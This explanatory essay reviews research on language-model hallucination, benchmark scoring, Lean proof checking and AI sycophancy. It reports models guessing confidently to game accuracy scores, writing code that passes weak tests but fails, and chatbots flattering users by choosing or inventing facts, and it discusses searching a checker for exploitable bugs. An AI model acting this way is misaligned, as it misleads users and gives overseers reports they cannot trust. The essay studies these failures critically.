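Even a reward for correct answers can teach a chatbot to make things up. Developers test models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring encourages hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

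### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model should guess however small p is. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Four of the ten used a language model as the grader, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct and so reward guessing even more.

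The remedy is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. Guessing then beats abstaining only when

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the grader sets the penalty for a wrong answer to L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). At a confidence of 0.6, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 0.8 the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

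Examiners have long deducted marks from students for wrong answers, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose that graders state the penalty in the question, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes, and a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. They want this done in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when a dozen other tests reward guessing.

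### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows of the table apply different penalties to the post's figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
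| Points with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. A penalty of about 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to reverse the order, so people who disagree about how heavily to penalise errors could still agree on which of these models is better. But if the penalty were 1 point, a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0 and beat both models. By that standard, the newer model still guessed too often, since it got only 46% of the questions it attempted right.

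OpenAI's announcement of the test, *Introducing SimpleQA*, described the ideal as many right answers and few wrong ones. But developers often quote only the accuracy, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*.

That version also reports an experiment in which four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, because models sometimes abstained when their first answer was correct. A developer who chose between versions on accuracy would therefore reject the method. When the question stated the penalty for wrong answers, the method scored better,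 so developers had a reason to adopt it.

### Penalties on the leaderboards of 2026

Some widely read leaderboards now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each error. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company added the test to its headline index when it dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. In a separate test of legal work, the company gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

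Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Omniscience test with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained on fewer than that. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not get right, but its net score is lower, so it must know fewer of the answers. The size of the penalty for wrong answers could decide which model comes first. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable's score would fall to about 43, and Argon would need to get only half of the questions right to overtake it.

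The hallucination rate (the 4% figure for Argon) is easy to game if nobody reads it alongside accuracy. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can score that low by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, which for a model that knows very little means declining nearly everything.

It is harder to tell whether the new scoring has changed how models behave. On that earlier leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of questions and wrong on about 24%, twice the share for Fable 5.2. Of the questions it did not get right, Fable 5.1 answered about 73% wrongly, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 had kept guessing at the old rate, its share of wrong answers would still have fallen to about 15%. Most of the improvement came from knowing more, and a few points came from guessing less. The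 comparison is rough because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons to discourage guessing.

### Causes that scoring cannot remove

Models would produce falsehoods even if no benchmark rewarded guessing. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that does this well should sometimes invent facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the theory predicts that it will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

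Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, could count letters reliably by spelling out the word. Some errors repeat falsehoods in the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept these causes, and their claim about scoring is meant to explain why later training does not replace more of the resulting errors with "I don't know".

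A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer despite a 3-point penalty and lose 0.6 points per question on average. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was accurate after the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence less accurate.

Users may be another obstacle. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Guess-Rewarding Evaluations Drive AI Hallucinations, Proposes Scoring Fix* notes that frequent refusals can make a model less useful, and a user who wants an answer may give a thumbs-down to "I don't know". As in the previous section, the honest answer disappoints users, who often fail to catch a bluff that pleases them. A company could therefore penalise guesses in its tests while rewarding them through user ratings. This weakens the case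 for blaming leaderboards. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and OpenAI can choose its own training rewards whatever the leaderboards measure.

### Rejecting every wrong answer

Mathematics offers a stricter test. Every step in a formal proof follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic, so software can check the proof without judging whether it is convincing. Lean is the most popular software of this kind among mathematicians (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

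With a reliable checker, guessing does no harm. Suppose a system attempts a proof 1,000 times and 1% of its attempts are correct. A careful human judge who accepts every correct proof and one in ten of the wrong ones would pass 10 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted proofs would be false. A checker that makes no mistakes would pass only the 10 correct ones, and more attempts would raise the chance of success without letting a false proof through. Training against this checker also would not reward persuasive writing, whereas training against the human judge could teach the system which errors the judge misses.

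Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much labour for this to matter much. According to Hales, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Both were formal versions of proofs that mathematicians already had.

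On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. No person could read that much code, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

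They relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. The questions were whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other one, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical files. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology logged the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and one independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

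### What the checker does not guarantee

A proof checker does not test whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of the easy version.

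The Riemann proof avoided this danger because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts check by hand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added it. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. Other results are harder to vouch for. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, largely outside Mathlib. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

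A paper can also come with valid Lean code that does not prove its main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, though a reader could easily assume it did. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a checker would have caught.

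The checker is also software, and a system that searches hard enough for accepted proofs might find a bug instead of a valid proof. This would be a case of extremal Goodhart. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs that people found with AI help in Lean and similar programs. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. In response, he built a checker with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. That checker, another of the same kind, and several ordinary checkers all accepted the Riemann proof, so an undetected bug is a very unlikely explanation for the result.

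A proof can also be valid without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. Two days after the release, KIberblick reported that nobody had yet understood the Riemann proof. Mathematicians could already build on the theorem, but they still had to extract any new ideas from the proof that might help with other problems. Lean cannot check whether those ideas are explained well.

### Questions without a checker

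Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. These are early findings from one programme, and the researchers plan to repeat the work with newer models. In a separate note, Narayanan accepts that developers could soon overcome the agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgement.

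If progress depends on having a reliable signal to optimise, we would expect this gap, but the rejected papers do not establish that cause. Open-ended research may also be harder for other reasons, such as because the work takes longer. Many tasks fall between the two extremes. Software tests, for example, check a program only on the cases someone thought to include. This is how the model trained on two easy tests per problem learned to write programs that passed inspection but failed on other cases.

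Narayanan also argues that gains in researchers' productivity are immediately obvious, while real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so people optimise for productivity instead of progress. Formal checking does not remove this problem, even in mathematics. If universities or companies rewarded the number of theorems proved, AI could produce any number of true theorems that nobody needed.

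## The rule-discovery experiment: what an agreeable assistant does to one investigator

Few questions can be settled by a proof checker, but people can still test an idea by looking for cases that would refute it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason found that they rarely do. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each one, they learned whether it followed the rule. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8, 10, 12, learn that it fitted, and grow more confident. The rule was "increasing numbers", so trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

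Proposing examples that fit a guess is a reasonable strategy when few cases follow the true rule. It fails when the guess is a special case of the true rule, because every example that fits the guess also fits the rule.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had a chatbot choose the examples. They recruited 557 people online and changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even". Each participant saw 2, 4, 6, stated a guess, and rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed another triple. After three rounds, the final guess was based on 2, 4, 6 and two triples from the chatbot. Half the participants finished the study within 5.4 minutes.

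| How the chatbot chose its triples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number triples | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions (the default chatbot) | 5.9% |

People found the rule least often with the default chatbot, and the examples they saw seem to be the reason. False information does not explain the result, since the chatbot's triples followed the true rule. Praise does not explain it either, because more people found the rule with the chatbot that praised them than with the default one.

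Random triples may have worked better than deliberate contradictions because they ruled out more guesses at once. To contradict "increases by 2", the chatbot might show 2, 8, 14. Those numbers still increase in equal steps, so the participant can move to another guess that is nearly as narrow. A triple such as 84, 12, 40 rules out every guess about order or spacing.

Participants became more confident in the conditions where fewer of them found the rule. Their confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points when the triples fitted their guess and by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with contradicting triples and by 56.8 with random ones. Most people who saw random triples still failed to find the rule, but they had apparently realised that their first guess was wrong.

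### How firm the results are

The most direct test of the theory compares triples that fitted the guess with triples that contradicted it. Discovery rates differed by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one, but only on a one-sided test, and the 95% confidence interval just included zero. The evidence for the large gap between the default chatbot and random triples is much stronger, although Batista and Griffiths had not listed that gap among their predictions.

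They also conclude that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm guesses. For discovery, they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the default chatbot's discovery rate. That standard is loose, so "similar" would be safer than "equivalent".

More people also dropped out of the random condition, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples fitted their guesses. If frustrated people left, those who remained may have been better at the task. But even if 16.1% of the random group also gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default rate. If none of the people who left had changed their confidence, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

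The experiment does not establish why the default chatbot chose as it did, and Batista and Griffiths leave the question open. One possible explanation is training on approval. Another is that the model treated a stated guess as a request to verify it.

### Why examples drawn from a guess mislead

Batista and Griffiths show that such examples would mislead even a perfectly rational person who did not know how the chatbot chose them. They model a Bayesian user, meaning one who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Let p(h) be the user's belief in rule h, and p(d | h) the chance of seeing example d if h is the true rule. On seeing d, the user's belief becomes

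p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) × p(h′)

where the sum covers every rule h′ that the user considers possible.

An unbiased chatbot draws d from the true rule, so the user gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic one draws d from h*, the rule the user has just stated. In the model, users state each rule as often as they believe it, so someone who gives a rule a 70% chance states it 70% of the time. Example d therefore turns up with probability

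Σ p(d | h*) × p(h*)

This is the same sum as the denominator of the user's formula. The average belief after the example is p(h | d) times this probability, added up over all examples. The two sums cancel, leaving Σ p(d | h) × p(h), which equals p(h), so the average belief has not changed. The true rule does not appear in the calculation, so it cannot have influenced the result.

Suppose there are two possible rules. The narrow one fits 50 triples, and the broad one, which is true, fits those 50 and 4,950 others. Users start out thinking the two equally likely. If a user states the narrow rule, the chatbot draws one of the 50 triples that fit it. That triple had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 5,000 chance under the broad one, so the odds move to 100 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule, and the user's belief in it rises to 99%. If a user states the broad rule,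 the chatbot draws from all 5,000 triples, and 99% of the time it draws one that doesn't fit the narrow rule and so refutes it.

| Average belief in the narrow rule after one example | Users who stated the narrow rule | Users who stated the broad rule | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot draws from the user's guess | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| Chatbot draws from the true rule | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With the sycophantic chatbot, nearly everyone becomes almost certain, but half of them are wrong. A survey that recorded only the average belief would show no change.

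The calculation depends on the user's mistake about where the example came from. A user who knew that the chatbot had drawn it from the narrow rule would learn nothing from it and stay at 50%. The calculation also assumes that users notice how unlikely a random triple from the broad rule is to fit the narrow one. Real people probably reason less precisely, and the 9.5-point rise in the experiment is far smaller than the calculated jump from 50% to 99%.

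### A model of delusional spirals

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) responds to reported cases of ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality by modelling 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a Bayesian user. The user starts out considering a true claim and a false one equally likely, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". In each round, she voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then receives two new facts, each of which has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim and otherwise favours the false one. It reports one of these facts to her, and she revises her belief.

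The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that the chatbot is sycophantic in a given round. When it is, it reports whatever will most strengthen the view she has just voiced, inventing the fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. If she reaches 99% confidence in the false claim, Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

A naive user believes that the chatbot is always impartial, so each report multiplies her odds on the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Since 1.5¹² is about 130, she passes 99% confidence in the false claim once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)¹², or 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

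With π at 1, every report supports what she has just said, so her early remarks largely determine what she ends up believing. Half of the simulated users became convinced of the false claim. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. Even with π at 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused some spirals, but fewer, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinions.

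They estimate from earlier tests that π is between 50% and 70% for leading models. That may be too high for questions of fact, because Batista and Griffiths, citing the same tests, report that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

### When the chatbot may state only true facts

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing anything, for instance by making it cite sources. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that could report only the two true facts but could still choose between them. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still increased with π.

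A chatbot trying to support the false claim needs only one of the two facts to favour it. Both facts favour the true claim with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chatbot succeeds the other 64% of the time.

| View the user has just voiced | Chance that a random fact supports it | Chance that a sycophantic chatbot has a true fact that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The true claim | 60% | 84% |
| The false claim | 40% | 64% |

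Once a naive user leans towards the false claim, most of what a fully sycophantic chatbot tells her supports it, even though everything it says is true. By this arithmetic, if conversations had no limit, about 15% of naive users talking to the sycophantic chatbot would reach 99% confidence in the false claim, compared with 0.8% of those talking to an impartial one.

A real chatbot usually has more than two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find one that supports the false claim 99.4% of the time. Reducing hallucinations is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from selecting facts that support a false claim. The simulated shop assistants in Liang and colleagues' study similarly learned to mislead customers with true statements.

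### What a warning can do

Another remedy is to tell users that chatbots may flatter them. The informed user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and revises her estimate of π along with her belief about vaccines.

Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. When the rate of sycophancy, π, was 0.6 or above, spirals became less common as π rose, because the investigator could easily detect the flattery and gave the chatbot's reports little weight. But at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. She can't easily tell whether a run of agreement means that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right, because she has only the conversation to go on.

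Combining the two remedies did not eliminate spirals either. For an informed user, the chatbot limited to true facts was more dangerous than the one that made facts up, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

The remaining risk is small for an ideal reasoner. The informed user can be wrong only about π, so a general result in probability theory limits how often she will reach 99% confidence in the false claim to at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Real users may also discount flattery less than the model's user does. Chat transcripts show that two men who developed delusions came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and continued anyway.

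### How often chatbots take the user's side

One set of experiments on people concerns quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They calculated the share of approvals among answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action.

The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. For general requests for advice, the human rate was 39% and the models' average was 48 higher. A chart in the paper labels its bars as differences from the 39% baseline, which implies a rate of 87% for the models. A relative rise of 48% would give only 58%. On Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models approved in 51%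 of cases and the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. For descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, the models' rate was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which matches the headline figure.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats the percentage wording for the advice questions, which makes the gap sound much smaller than it was. However, the rates leave out answers that took no explicit position. Typically only 885 of a model's 3,027 answers counted, so 87% is the share of counted answers that approved.

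### What agreement did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

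Neither using a warm tone nor telling people whether a human or an AI had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. People rated the reply as less trustworthy when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

These figures compare approval with disapproval, so they do not measure the effect of consulting a chatbot. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, the preprint of the same paper). No group used a neutral chatbot or went without a chatbot. The researchers also deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts, so some who became less sure of themselves may have been right in the first place.

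The agreeable chatbot scored higher than the critical one on every measure of approval. In the live experiment, people rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as others used such words for the critical chatbot.

### Political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs, so here the researchers could compare sycophantic conversations with an unrelated one.

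Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people made their attitudes less so. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. They also had a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy after talking to the sycophantic ones. They treated a source that had adapted to them as if it were independent, much as the naive user does in the Bayesian models.

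Most of these effects came from chatbots with special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the political experiments. In the rule-discovery game, however, even the default chatbot raised people's confidence.

### Evidence that ordinary chatbots help

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the experiment that most strongly challenges the simple account. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how far to revise a belief after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one told to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

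The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

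More sycophancy weakened the effect, but even the more sycophantic chatbot did not leave people significantly further apart than no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, as the informed user does in the spiral model. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users, which fits this explanation.

The difference from the rule-discovery game probably comes from what the chatbot could contribute. A language model can draw on a good deal of information about investing and probability, and people can still learn something new from a biased selection of it. In the game, the chatbot contributed only its choice of triples. Batista and Griffiths also had no group without a chatbot, so their experiment does not show that people investigate worse with one than without. Their fivefold gap is between the default chatbot and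 random examples of the true rule, which real investigators seldom have.

### Where approval stops rising

If users reward agreement and companies train on their ratings, each new version might be more agreeable than the last, though the evidence suggests that this process has a limit. Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so their experiment shows that people prefer ordinary levels of agreement to disapproval, but not that they want more agreement than they already get.

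*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a wider range. The researchers gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions and had people use it either to discuss policy questions (200 participants) or to get feedback on emails they had written (198). They also measured how often each version answered correctly on a test in which a user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer.

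| Version | Right answers under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other versions |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version with no instructions |

A fourth, mildly sycophantic version also got ratings similar to the default's. Users rated the accurate version lower even though it had instructions to stay respectful. It did not change their opinions significantly more often than the others, though it was more likely than the default to make them less confident. Final emails were equally good with all four versions. Each study had about 50 people per version, so the experiments could have missed modest differences.

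Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and considered it less useful. People were also slightly less willing to use it again, although this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers also tested 102 other models, which were about as sycophantic on average as the ordinary chatbot, and found no increase in sycophancy over time.

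Together, these experiments suggest that approval rises as a chatbot becomes less critical, then levels off or falls somewhere near the current default. That is roughly where we would expect models to settle if companies had already trained them on approval. Market pressure may therefore do little to make the average chatbot more sycophantic, but a company would lose approval if it made its chatbot more accurate by having it disagree more. A minority of users could also want much more agreement than the average suggests, including some of the people who asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

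### From a short game to a long investigation

The rule-discovery game is most relevant to questions where many facts fit a mistaken idea and believing it has no immediate bad consequences. Someone developing a private theory of physics or of a relative's illness may be in that position. A programmer is less exposed, because code that doesn't run shows that the chatbot was wrong. Participants in the game also earned only $1.10 and had no attachment to their guesses, whereas people with strong political or personal beliefs may be harder to sway in either direction.

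Real users can also ask for random examples without stating a guess. This would avoid the bias in the derivation, which enters only through h*, the guess that the user reveals. But people may not think to do this. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people looking up caffeine typed searches such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and did not realise that this would slant the results. Withholding a guess may not be enough with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, since Jain and colleagues found that models could sometimes infer a student's politics from such conversations.

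All the main experiments here measured people during or just after short conversations. Over months, an investigator would normally also meet colleagues, friends and critics who know other facts and have less reason to agree. But an investigator who starts to find these people harder work than a chatbot may avoid them, and so hear fewer of the objections that the chatbot leaves out. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in its title from five studies with 3,075 participants.

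## What happens when a whole community relies on the same systems

An investigator who avoids critics may still discover a mistake later if colleagues pursue other ideas and publish what they find. This safeguard works only while somebody is testing those alternatives.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled the problem in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. They use whichever looks better and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. Suppose doctors know that the old treatment cures 50% of patients, but not that the new one cures 60%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment will cure four or fewer about 17% of the time. If every doctor hears of such a result and goes back to the old treatment, nobody collects the data that would expose the mistake. If two groups each run a trial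 without sharing results at first, both will get such a poor result only about 3% of the time. If only one does, the other can later correct it.

Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to settle on an option but more often settled on the better one. They benefited from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test both options and then ends. Disagreement can also last too long. In 2018 Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall published a model in which scientists give less weight to evidence from people who disagree with them. Some communities in the model split permanently, with one group stuck on the worse option, even though everyone wanted the truth.

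How much diversity helps depends on the problem. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research in which closely connected groups did best when every improvement led towards the same solution, while groups with fewer connections did better when there were many dead ends. In another experiment it cites, people who could see one another's estimates gave more similar answers, became less accurate as a group and grew more confident.

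### Copying an adviser and listening to a flatterer

Suppose 101 investigators vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because it fails only if at least 51 of them are wrong.

Now suppose the investigators all have the same adviser, who is also right 60% of the time. On each question, each investigator either copies the adviser or relies on their own judgement.

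| Chance that an investigator copies the adviser | Each investigator is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 60% | 91% |
| 20% | 60% | 74% |
| 30% | 60% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

A modest amount of copying is enough to cause most of the loss in the majority's accuracy. When the adviser is wrong, the copiers all err in the same direction, and the others are too few to outvote them reliably. Investigators can't detect this from their own records, because each of them is still right 60% of the time. A better adviser can even make the trade-off harder to see. If everyone copies an adviser who is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, while the majority's falls from 98% to 90%.

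If a chatbot instead flatters investigators by telling each one that their view is correct, nobody's vote changes and the majority is still right 98% of the time, but the investigators become more confident. Someone who is 60% confident has odds of 1.5 to 1. If they treat each confirmation as the opinion of another independent investigator, five confirmations raise the odds to 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which is 92% confidence. It would then take seven dissenting colleagues to change this person's mind, up from two before the flattery.

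Feeling no need to compare conclusions does no harm if the group votes immediately and accepts the result. It matters when people have to persuade one another, or when they hold different evidence and a vote would not combine it. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated the second case with two old theories of burning. In one, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and in the other, it absorbs oxygen. Half the agents measured the gas absorbed, which fitted both theories, and half measured the change in mass, which fitted only oxygen. When agents shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Investigators who did not compare their conclusions would miss that correction.

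### The same advice for everyone

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 research teams that share an AI adviser. Each team's strategy consists of 20 either-or decisions, such as which screening software or animal model to use. In the main runs, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a change that helps one team may hurt another. The AI can advise on only ten of the decisions.

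In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking to its neighbours and copying the most successful one if that would be an improvement. Otherwise, it either consults the AI or tries changing one decision in its own area of expertise. The simplest AI gives every team that asks the current best team's answers to the ten decisions. The researchers compared it with one that picks at random from the top tenth of teams, and with a personalised one that finds the single change most useful to the team asking.

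| AI's advice | When the ten decisions are largely separate from the rest | When the two sets are closely linked |
|---|---|---|
| Best team's answers | Better final results, mainly at low to moderate use | Little benefit, and harm at high use |
| Answers from a random top team | Better results, even at higher use | Little benefit, and harm at high use |
| Best single change for this team | Better results | Much better results |

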